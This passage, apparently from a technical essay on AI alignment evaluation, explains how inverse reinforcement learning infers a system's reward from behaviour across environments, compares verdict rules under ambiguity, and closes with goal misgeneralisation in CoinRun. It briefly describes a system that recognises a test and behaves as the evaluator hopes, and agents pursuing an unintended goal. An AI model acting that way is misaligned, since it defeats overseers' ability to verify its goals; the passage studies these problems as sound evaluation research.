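The cleaning robot shows how much ambiguity this leaves. H gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends with the room clean, so it depends on the next state. Potential shaping turns H into a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each step that starts with the room clean, and this version ranks policies as H does under any dynamics. Here is the shaped version beside two other rewards that depend only on the state and action and fit the robot's behaviour in the old room equally well. The new room is the one with the jammed brush and the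 air filter.

| Reward | Sweep a dirty room | Wait in a dirty room | Sweep a clean room | Wait in a clean room | Best policy in the old room | Best policy in the new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For starting clean (H, shaped) | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | Always sweep | Always wait |
| For sweeping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always sweep | Always sweep |
| For sweeping, with a potential of −10 for a clean room | −8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Always sweep | Always wait |

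When rewards can depend on the next state, the reward for sweeping and the reward for a clean room differ by S′-redistribution. If we rule out that dependence, they differ by the averaged shaping term instead, and they still lead to opposite policies in the new room. The restriction therefore doesn't help the evaluator.

The third reward gives the right policy in the new room, but it fails after a much milder change. Suppose there is no filter, waiting leaves the room dirty, and the brush fails one time in eight. Sweeping is still optimal under H, where it now earns 0.875 per step on average, and under the reward for sweeping. Under the third reward, sweeping a dirty room gives −8 and leads to a clean room seven times in eight, where the robot can then get 10 by waiting. Sweeping and then waiting is therefore worth −8 + 0.9 × 0.875 × 10 = −0.125. Waiting in the dirty room is worth 0, so the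 robot stops sweeping. With a potential of −100 in place of −10, it would stop if the brush failed about one time in 80.

A tighter restriction, allowing the reward to depend only on the state, works better. The averaged shaping term must then be the same for every action in a given state. In the old room, sweeping leads to a clean room and waiting leads to a dirty one, so the term can be the same only if the clean and dirty rooms have the same potential. The reward can then vary only by a constant added to every step, which never changes the ranking of policies when the robot goes on forever. If a noisy robot sweeps nine times in ten, its reward must be about 2.4 higher for a clean room than for a dirty one. The evaluator can predict the robot's behaviour after any change of dynamics or discount factor, and judges it aligned.

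Other restrictions can remove potential shaping altogether. Skalse and Abate mention the set of reward functions that reward only one kind of step, no two of which differ by potential shaping. But they warn that a restriction is legitimate only if the true reward function satisfies it, and that their negative results about wrong assumptions mostly still hold under such restrictions.

The state-only verdict on the robot shows why the warning matters. Restricting rewards to states made the verdict stable by excluding the reward for sweeping, which is an action. If the robot does value sweeping, the stable verdict is wrong. Defending the restriction would require a reason to think the robot cannot value an action for its own sake. The robot's behaviour in the old room gives no such reason, but its behaviour in a second room might.

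## Observing the system in several environments to narrow the candidates

When the candidate reward functions favour different behaviour in a new environment, watching the system there shows which of them are wrong. The rewards for sweeping and for a clean room both favoured sweeping in the old room, but once the brush has jammed and the air filter is running, only the first still does. If the robot waits, we can rule out the reward for sweeping.

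One new environment rarely removes every wrong candidate. For example, the reward for sweeping with a potential of −10 for a clean room makes the robot wait in the new room, as H does. We need a third environment to separate the two, such as the one where the brush fails one time in eight and only H keeps the robot sweeping.

### How two rooms can determine a reward

An evaluator can learn more from a noisy optimiser by using how often it takes each action. Suppose the robot sweeps on nine steps in ten in the old room, whether the room is clean or dirty, and its reward depends only on the state and action. At the standard noise level, the rewards that fit are those that give 2.2 + 0.9k for sweeping and −k for starting a step in a clean room, plus any constant. The number k is the potential of a clean room relative to a dirty one, and the robot's behaviour in the old room does not constrain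 it.

These rewards predict different behaviour in the new room. Sweeping earns 2.2 + 0.9k immediately. It also leaves the room dirty instead of clean, which changes the value of the next step by 0.9k. The log-odds of sweeping are therefore 2.2 + 1.8k, so the frequency of sweeping in the new room determines k.

| Steps spent sweeping in the new room | k | Reward for sweeping | Reward for starting a step in a clean room |
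|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | −2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The reward in the last row is a scaled and shaped copy of H, so a robot that sweeps on one step in ten in the new room ranks policies the same way H does under any dynamics. A robot that sweeps half the time has a reward for both sweeping and cleanliness.

### Environments of the evaluator's choosing

Amin and Singh studied perfect optimisers whose reward depends only on the state. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about that reward. *Representational* ambiguity comes from scaling, added constants and the zero reward, and no number of experiments can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when a particular environment doesn't distinguish two rewards, and observing the system in other environments can remove it.

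In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls separates these explanations. If y is then 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent chooses y, it places some value on y. With γ = 0.9, an agent that settles on one square for good would make this choice only if y were worth at least 48% (0.9⁷) as much as x.

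An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely needs very few environments. The first few offer the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of possible best states each time, and a similar set finds the worst state. In each remaining environment, the agent chooses between every other state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 21 are enough.

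Experimenters can rarely build whatever environment they like, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed set. The rule picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested the approach in simulated mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best single-maze method still misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average. In a follow-up with Nan Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they made generalising to new tasks the explicit goal.

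### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues showed that observing noisy optimisers in two environments can determine their reward up to an additive constant, when that reward depends on the state and action. The agents in both environments must have the same reward, and the environments must be *value-distinguishing*, meaning that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, is potential shaping (averaged over next states) in both. The other possible result is that no reward fits both sets of behaviour.

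Cao and colleagues did not give a practical way to check this condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to computing the rank of a matrix. Let Pₐ and P′ₐ be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments, and γ and γ′ the discount factors. The matrix is built by placing I − γPₐ and I − γ′P′ₐ side by side for each action and stacking the results. With N states, it has 2N columns, one for each unknown potential in each environment. Two noisy optimisers determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2N − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

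Most pairs of environments seem to meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all 100 trials. It can also hold when only the discount factor differs, as it does in the cleaning robot's old room, because sweeping and waiting lead to different states there.

If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does for a delivery robot, observing the agent in more environments will never fully determine its reward. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it never affects a choice. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the variable. For example, we cannot tell from the behaviour of a trading program too small to move the market whether its reward is higher in a crash. This matters if the program grows large enough to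 cause one.

An evaluator can often predict behaviour without identifying the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments *generalise* to a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would not narrow the candidates further. Every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the first two then gives the right policy in the third. This is another rank condition, so an evaluator who knows the dynamics can check it before watching the agent in any of the environments. In a grid world with random wind, observing an agent under four different wind distributions was enough to predict its behaviour under any other, although the reward remained ambiguous.

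### How different the environments must be

The rank conditions assume that the evaluator knows the policies exactly. With finite evidence, two environments can satisfy these conditions and still, together, barely narrow the candidate reward functions.

Suppose the robot's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in the old room. A robot rewarded for sweeping still sweeps on 90% of steps, while one rewarded for starting in a clean room now sweeps on 87.6%. This difference settles in principle which reward is right, but we would have to watch about 1,800 steps to tell them apart with 95% reliability. In the room with the jammed brush and the filter, where the frequencies are 90% and 10%, three steps would be enough.

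Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with an angle in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rewards that fit a noisy agent's policy in one environment form a flat set, like a line or a plane, and limited data gives that set some thickness. Two thick sets that cross almost at right angles overlap only in a small region, but two that are almost parallel overlap over a long stretch. The relevant quantity is θ, the second *principal angle* between the sets. The first is always zero because adding a constant fits everywhere. If the learned reward explains the behaviour in both environments to within an error e, the loss from using it under any other dynamics is at most

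C · e / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the size of the problem and how noisy the agent is. The theorem requires every state to have some minimum chance of a visit under any policy.

For the old room and the room with the jammed brush and filter, θ is about 84°. For the old room with two discount factors, θ is only about 3.3°, so 1/sin²(θ/2) is about 530 times larger.

An example in the same work shows how wrong an inferred reward can be when the angle is small. An agent likes one of two states. In the first environment its actions have no effect, and in the second they have almost none, so the exact opposite of its reward explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave the state it likes. The opposite reward implies that the agent leaves 64% of the time, but it actually leaves 34%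 of the time, so the opposite reward fails my own rough standard for a useful prediction.

### Choosing environments actively

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it helps to know which environment to try next. Victor Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed set and watches an agent noisily optimise its reward there. The learner tries to estimate the weights of the reward's known features well enough to predict behaviour that is good by the agent's own reward in every environment in the set.

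The method relies on the curvature of V\*(w), the highest value, including the bonus for randomness, that any policy can achieve in an environment when the reward has weights w. The curvature in a given direction is the second derivative of V\*, and it measures how strongly the agent's behaviour responds when the weights change in that direction. For a single choice between two actions at the standard noise level, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. It is 0.25 when the agent is equally likely to choose either action and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure of one, so close decisions reveal the most about the weights.

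No amount of observation in an environment reveals anything about the reward along a direction where the curvature is zero. Potential shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states are such directions. Removing them leaves the environment's *identifiable subspace*, and combining these subspaces across the menu of environments gives everything that observation can reveal.

The learner proceeds in two phases:

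1. In the warm-up, it cycles through the menu, because it cannot yet tell which environments are informative. The curvature depends on the weights it is trying to learn.
2. In the active phase, it compares what each environment would reveal in every direction with what the observations so far have revealed. It picks the environment with the largest ratio, updates its estimate and repeats.

This rule works because curvature also measures how much damage a mistake does. When the agent's behaviour in an environment depends heavily on a poorly known weight, a wrong estimate of that weight would do the most damage there, and observing the agent there would correct the estimate fastest.

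After the warm-up, the worst loss across the menu falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of identifiable directions, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the menu, the bound has a second term, a bias from directions that matter there but that no environment on the menu reveals. Only a different menu can reduce this bias, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

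These bounds concern the agent's own reward, but an evaluator needs to predict human reward. The bounds still help with that, because at the standard noise level the loss equals the relative entropy between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories. By Pinsker's inequality, a loss of 0.02 means that the two distributions differ by at most 0.1 in the probability they assign to any event. The predicted score under H is then off by at most 10% of the gap in H between the best and worst possible trajectories.

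In simulations with 100 small mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. This result came from a variant that skips the warm-up and isn't covered by the theorems. The full method caught up with that variant after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection had no advantage when all the available environments revealed the same information.

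The learner often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. An agent that wanders at random in such a maze shows that it places equal value on all the squares it can reach. A task the system cannot complete may therefore be a useful test for an evaluator.

### Combining kinds of evidence

The gain from a second environment is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If each of two sources of evidence can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They suggest that evidence from several environments could reduce ambiguity in this way.

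Sometimes a second kind of evidence from the same environment is enough. The cleaning robot's behaviour in the old room leaves undetermined only k, the difference between its reward for waiting in a dirty room and its reward for waiting in a clean one. If the robot could compare those two steps, with the usual noise in its answers, the answers would determine k without a second room. This requires the robot to answer truthfully, whereas observing it in a second room requires only that it keep acting on its reward.

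A better statistical method cannot replace the missing evidence. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a policy for one environment from demonstrations in another. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. The paper's alternative solves both problems together, which cancels the direct effect of one kind of error in the first stage, but it needs demonstrations that cover the situations the new policy will meet. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

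But the method must first select one of the rewards that fit, by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A common convention sets the reward for a default action to zero. If waiting is the default, this convention selects the reward for sweeping, whatever the robot really values, and implies that the robot will keep sweeping with a jammed brush. The coupled method would estimate that reward more precisely, but this wouldn't make it more likely to be the right one.

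### Planning the tests and recognising failure

An evaluator who only needs a verdict can ignore differences between candidates that don't affect it. A sensible first step is to find two surviving candidates with opposite verdicts and look for an environment in which they predict clearly different behaviour. The evaluator can calculate the angle between environments and the rank condition for generalising in advance. Since a small error in the estimated dynamics can change a rank, Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin that the calculation must clear. If testing environments one at a time is impractical, a version of the active method chooses them all before the first observation, with a looser guarantee.

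Holding one environment back is also worthwhile. If the surviving candidates all predict the same behaviour there and the system does something else, at least one assumption is false.

Two environments usually provide more equations than unknowns, so an evaluator can detect failure even without a held-out test. The cleaning robot has one spare equation, which requires the log-odds of sweeping to change by the same amount from a dirty room to a clean one in both environments. No reward over states and actions would fit a robot that swept equally often in clean and dirty rooms before the change but mostly in dirty ones afterwards. With 18 states and five actions, there are 55 such checks. A failed check doesn't identify which assumption is wrong. For perfect optimisers, the evaluator must also check whether a non-constant reward fits, because the zero reward passes every check.

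A wrong noise level in the behavioural model goes unnoticed, but it changes only the reward's scale. Other departures from the model are more serious. Villin and colleagues show that when some nearby reward explains the behaviour, these departures add an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

### What the results assume

All these methods work only if the system has the same reward function in every environment. If the reward function could change between environments, behaviour in one would be no evidence about the reward function in another.

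They also need a known behavioural model, including how the agent discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the earlier theorems, including those of Cao and colleagues, all assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent that discounts hyperbolically, and so is especially impatient about short delays.

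Two environments suffice only if the reward does not vary with the next state. If it can, observing one environment with N states and A actions determines at most N(A − 1) numbers. The reward has N²A numbers, N of which cannot be recovered because of potential-based shaping. The evaluator therefore needs at least (NA − 1)/(A − 1) environments, which is three for the cleaning robot and 133 for a system with 100 states and four actions. Even then, the ambiguity from shaping remains unless the discount factor also changes between environments.

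Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A system that recognises a test could behave as if it had whichever reward function the evaluator hopes to find.

### Aligned relative to a set of environments

Under these assumptions, an evaluator can make a precise but limited claim about alignment. Let 𝒫 be the environments in which the evaluator has observed the system, and 𝒬 the environments the verdict is meant to cover. The system is *aligned relative to* 𝒬 if every permitted reward that fits its behaviour throughout 𝒫 counts as aligned in every environment in 𝒬.

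If 𝒬 contains only observed environments and the evaluator knows the complete policy in each, the evaluator can score those policies by H without inferring a reward. An inferred reward is useful when 𝒬 also contains unobserved environments. In the windy grid, observations under four wind distributions can support a verdict for every wind distribution, because all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same policy. These observations don't support a verdict for a grid in which the agent can control the wind.

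## Giving a verdict when the remaining candidates disagree

An evaluator sometimes has to give a verdict while several candidate reward functions still fit the behaviour. The next test environment may cost too much to build, or the owner may need an answer before another test can be run.

Suppose the cleaning robot has worked only in the old room, where it always sweeps. Three candidate rewards remain: a *cleanliness reward*, which ranks policies as H does under any dynamics; the *sweeping reward*; and a *shaped sweeping reward*, with a potential of −10 for a clean room. The owner may move the robot to the jammed-brush room, which has an air filter, or to the worn-brush room, which has no filter and where the brush fails one time in eight. The table shows what the robot would do with each reward, and its return under H.

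| Robot's reward | Worn-brush room | Jammed-brush room |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | Always sweeps, 8.75 | Always waits, 10 |
| Sweeping | Always sweeps, 8.75 | Always sweeps, 0 |
| Shaped sweeping | Always waits, 0 | Always waits, 10 |

A robot with the cleanliness reward behaves well in both rooms. With either of the other two, it fails in one of them.

### Requiring unanimity

Under the most cautious rule, a system is aligned if every candidate counts as aligned, misaligned if none does, and indeterminate otherwise. The robot's status is indeterminate in both new rooms.

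This rule resembles one from the philosophy of vagueness. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view *supervaluationism*. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false, and so is "the blob is red". But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the border puts the blob on both sides. A truth table with a third value for "indefinite" cannot give this result, because it would have to treat "pink and red" like "pink and pink", which is indefinite.

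The robot's verdicts are connected in the same way. "Aligned in the worn-brush room" and "aligned in the jammed-brush room" are both indeterminate, but on every candidate the robot is aligned in at least one of the two rooms. An owner who puts one such robot in each room can therefore count on at least one of them behaving well. An evaluator who kept only the separate verdicts, without the list of candidates, could not work this out.

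Critics find it odd that "one or the other" can be true when neither part is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Michael Tye objected that such a sentence merely would have been true if someone had made it precise. The objection doesn't apply to the robot if its code contains a reward that the evaluator hasn't seen, because "indeterminate" then just means "unknown". The objection is stronger if the reward is only a description that observers adopt because it fits, though even then there is a fact about what the robot will do in the next room.

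Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness, but the unanimity rule doesn't depend on which theory of vagueness is right. It needs only a definite list of candidates. With finite evidence the list may not be definite, because someone has to decide how badly a reward function must fit the behaviour to be excluded. Supervaluationists face a similar problem, since it can be unclear whether something is a borderline case.

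Removing candidates never overturns a unanimous verdict, as long as at least one remains, but covering more environments can. The next table shows the verdict for each possible list of remaining candidates, when "aligned" means aligned in every room covered.

| Rooms covered | Cleanliness only | Cleanliness and sweeping | Cleanliness and shaped sweeping | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old room | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
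| Old and worn-brush rooms | Aligned | Aligned | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Old, worn-brush and jammed-brush rooms | Aligned | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The unanimity rule never gives the verdict "misaligned", because the robot has done nothing that H would not favour, so a reward equivalent to H is always among the remaining candidates. Any verdict that stops being "aligned" therefore becomes "indeterminate". Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that any change of dynamics is enough to cause this if the evaluator allows all reward functions. In that case, the rule rarely gives a useful answer about a new environment.

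Under the opposite rule, a system counts as aligned if it is aligned according to at least one candidate. This rule also has a counterpart in the study of vagueness, *subvaluationism*, on which a borderline sentence is both true and false. The rule is nearly useless as a test of alignment, because every system that has behaved perfectly so far passes. An evaluator who treats the first reward that fits as the true one may be making the same mistake.

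### Limiting the worst case

Under the unanimity rule, a candidate that would cost people almost nothing can block a verdict as easily as one that would cost them everything. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the cost instead. Their framework has a *feasible set* 𝓡 of rewards that fit the evidence, a set of options x, and a loss L(r, x) from choosing x if r is the true reward. They choose the option whose largest loss is smallest, and call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task:

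I = min over x of max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x).

For example, suppose someone wants the best of three actions and the evidence leaves two possible rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The two rewards have different best actions, so the evidence fails the yes-or-no condition of Skalse and colleagues. But taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture of the first two actions would be better. This is a slip, because that mixture loses 0.5 on average if the first reward is the true one. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 10/11 and loses at most about 0.09 on average.

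The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another under an unknown reward. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, across all rewards in the feasible set, then reports the midpoint, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. Finding m and M is a convex optimisation problem, because returns are linear in the reward, and the number of samples required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee requires at least one reward that meets every constraint with some margin, so it doesn't cover demonstrations that the evaluator assumes to be exactly optimal.

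In a small simulation, a person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, and the true figure was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons were consistent with any figure from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reported 0.2, which could have been wrong by as much as 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

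An evaluator could put an AI system in Alice's place and estimate how strongly it prefers finishing a task to deleting files. The ends of the range of estimates would matter more than the midpoint. Alice's range includes zero, so the evidence does not show which policy she prefers.

### What to count as a loss

The user chooses the loss in this framework, and different losses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the owner of the jammed-brush room could use an old machine on a timer, which leaves the room clean on 40% of steps and so has a return of 4. Regret here is the return lost by not choosing the better of the two options.

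| Robot's reward | Return with the robot | Return with the machine | Regret if the owner picks the robot | Regret if the owner picks the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Sweeping | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shaped sweeping | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

An owner who wants the best guaranteed return picks the machine. An owner who wants the smallest possible regret picks the robot, because its maximum regret is 4, compared with 6 for the machine. With ten such rooms, the second owner could reduce the maximum average regret to 2.4 per room by putting robots in six and machines in four.

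Statisticians have found the same pattern in choosing policies from imperfect experiments. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Jörg Stoye for a planner who wants to minimise the largest regret. When the ambiguity is small compared with the sampling error, the planner should follow the evidence. As the ambiguity grows, the planner should randomise, and in extreme cases ignore the data.

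The worst-case rule is reasonable only if every candidate on the list is. If all reward functions are allowed and the dynamics have changed in every state, some candidate favours whatever policy is worst for people. The rule then assigns the largest possible loss to any system, however good its record. Limiting the size of the rewards avoids this, but the evaluator has to justify the limit.

### Choosing a representative

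In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the same researchers seek a compromise between trusting an arbitrary candidate and planning for the worst one. To carry an expert's behaviour over to a new environment, they choose the policy with the smallest average loss across the rewards that fit. They prove that planning with the average of those rewards gives this policy.

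Taking an average requires choosing weights, and weights that are even over rewards can be very uneven over behaviour. In the cleaning robot's old room, for example, suppose we draw the reward for each of the four combinations of state and action uniformly between −1 and 1. Always sweeping is then the best policy in about 34% of draws, always waiting in 34%, and switching the room between clean and dirty in 29%. Leaving the room as it is, by sweeping only when it is already clean, is best in just 3%.

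Lazzati and Metelli correct this by limiting the values of states and the value lost by departing from the best action, instead of limiting the rewards. Every policy with one definite action per state then gets the same weight in the original environment. The average of the fitting rewards, which they call the *centroid*, has a simple formula. For a perfect optimiser, in each state the expert visits, it is 1 for the action the expert takes and 0 for the others. In states the expert never visits, it is 1 divided by the number of actions for every action. For an MCE agent, it is the logarithm of each action's probability. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action.

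The formulas for a perfect optimiser and an MCE agent use no knowledge of the agent's goal to give the rewards that fit its behaviour in the states the expert visits. This does no harm in the original environment, since a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward. In a new environment, the centroid tends to favour repeating the expert's actions regardless of what they now do. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow, planning with the centroid produced much the same behaviour as copying the expert's actions.

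The cleaning robot's centroid is the sweeping reward. An evaluator who used it as the representative would call the robot aligned in the worn-brush room and misaligned in the jammed-brush room. The evaluator would be assuming that the robot values sweeping itself rather than its result, and nothing in the old room supports that assumption.

Averaging the three listed candidate rewards gives a different answer. Their mean is −2.33 for sweeping a dirty room, 0 for waiting in one, 1.37 for sweeping a clean room and 3.70 for waiting in one. A robot with this reward would always sweep in the worn-brush room and always wait in the jammed-brush room, as people want. The average is aligned in both rooms even though two of the three candidates are not. Planning with the average reward makes sense for someone choosing a policy on behalf of an expert whose reward is unknown. But a robot that already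 has a reward will act on that reward, not the average, so an evaluator should average the candidates' predictions rather than their rewards.

### Weighting the candidates by a prior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability before any observation, and updates it to a *posterior*. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to two uses for a posterior: finding policies that hold up under the remaining uncertainty, and seeing where more data would reduce the uncertainty that matters. The posterior also lets an evaluator weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

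Suppose the evaluator's prior gives 60% to the cleanliness reward, 30% to the sweeping reward and 10% to the shaped sweeping reward. The robot then has a 90% chance of being aligned in the worn-brush room, 70% in the jammed-brush room and 60% in both. Its expected return in the jammed-brush room is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the owner should prefer the robot to the machine.

These figures would be the same after a million steps in the old room. All three candidates predict the same behaviour there, so each observation D multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and

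P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

More data from the old room can separate these candidates from others, but it never changes their odds relative to each other. The 70% therefore comes entirely from the prior. The same limit applies to a Bayesian audit of a language model, and also when the prior favours simple rewards.

Economists know this problem. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a remedy by Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa, which uses a single prior for whatever the data can determine and every possible prior for the rest. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply this idea to interest rates by minimising the worst expected loss over everything the data cannot determine. Because the robot's policy in the old room is already known, applying the idea to the robot gives the worst-case rule again.

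An evaluator can also consider a range of priors, rather than just one or every possible one. The robot beats the machine in the jammed-brush room as long as the sweeping reward has a probability below 60%. If everyone involved puts that probability between 20% and 50%, they can agree to use the robot without agreeing on an exact figure.

Kitagawa and Martinalli's simulations of monetary policy also give some idea of how much treating a best estimate as the truth can worsen decisions. Doing so led to a median expected regret almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule when the central bank surprised the public each period, and three times when it announced its plans. Those losses came from estimation error, which more data would reduce. An evaluator who treats one candidate as the truth also ignores uncertainty, but more data from the same room would not reduce that uncertainty.

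### Ruling out actions

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only that a system will not take a particular action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask when an agent's behaviour in one environment can guarantee that it won't take that action in another. Unlike the cleaning robot example, their setup assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal (its utility) but not what the agent believes about how the world works.

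They call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its actions there are correct. Many sets of causal beliefs can meet this condition and still differ about a changed environment. The agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if at least one action is suboptimal under every such set of beliefs, so that the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one.

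Suppose the change fixes some variable Z at the value z. Let Y be the agent's utility, between 0 and 1, and let c be what the agent observes before acting. Write Pₐ and Eₐ for probabilities and averages in the old environment when the agent takes action a. By their Theorem 1, an observer can rule out action b exactly when some other action a satisfies

Eₐ[Y | c, z]Pₐ(c, z) / (Pₐ(c, z) + 1 − Pₐ(z)) − (E_b[Y | c, z]P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) > 0.

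The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from *a* after the change, and the second is the highest it could expect from *b*. If the agent observes nothing before acting, both denominators equal 1.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to get as many healthy outcomes as possible. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the old data, 40% of patients were already at that level.

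| Treatment | At that level, healthy outcome | At that level, unhealthy outcome | Not at that level | Healthy outcomes the AI could expect with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The old data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new level, so the AI could believe anything about them. In the worst case for B, its advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for A, its advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of patients had already been at the new level, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out A.

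Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in several environments tightens these bounds. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can never rule anything out.

The bounds also weaken if the AI pursues a proxy for the utility that the observer sees. If the AI uses its own definition of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the healthy outcomes in the data, the bounds widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the two definitions, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the old data provide no information about the choice. Being unsure of both the system's reward and its beliefs therefore leaves an evaluator with more ambiguity than being unsure of only one.

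The same approach works when the reward is unknown. In both of the robot's new rooms, one candidate reward favours sweeping and another favours waiting, so the evaluator can't rule out either action. But no candidate favours alternating between them. If alternating were the only dangerous behaviour, the evaluator could approve the robot without knowing which reward it has.

### Matching the rule to the decision

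The table applies the rules to the three candidates. The worst-case rule here allows a loss of 2 compared with the best possible return, and the prior rule requires an 80% probability of alignment.

| Rule | Worn-brush room | Jammed-brush room |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| At least one candidate | Aligned | Aligned |
| Worst case | Fails, with a loss of 8.75 | Fails, with a loss of 10 |
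| Centroid | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Average of the three rewards | Aligned | Aligned |
| Prior of 60%, 30% and 10% | Aligned, at 90% | Fails, at 70% |
| Ruling out actions | Neither action ruled out | Neither action ruled out |

Requiring unanimity makes sense for a certificate that other people will rely on, especially if "indeterminate" can lead to another test. The worst-case rule is a better guide than an average when a mistake would be irreversible, provided the evaluator can defend the list of candidates. A prior is most useful for repeated decisions with modest stakes, such as which of many rooms to give to robots, because experience with similar systems can inform the weights. If only a few actions would do serious harm, it makes sense to try to rule those out first, since this may succeed even when a general verdict isn't possible. The centroid is a reasonable default for imitating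 an expert in a familiar environment, but a poor basis for a verdict on alignment in a new one.

An evaluator should also choose the rule and its thresholds before working out what the candidates predict. Someone who chooses them afterwards can get almost any verdict on the jammed-brush room, and "aligned" would then depend on an arbitrary choice of rule instead of an arbitrary choice of reward function.

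## Applying the test to trained agents and language models

The cleaning robot has a reward, and the evaluator has to find out which one. With a trained neural network, the evaluator has to find out whether the network will still behave in ways that score well on its training reward when conditions change.

### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right. The only reward was for reaching the coin, but a reward for reaching the right-hand end fits those levels equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding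 the obstacles. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal.

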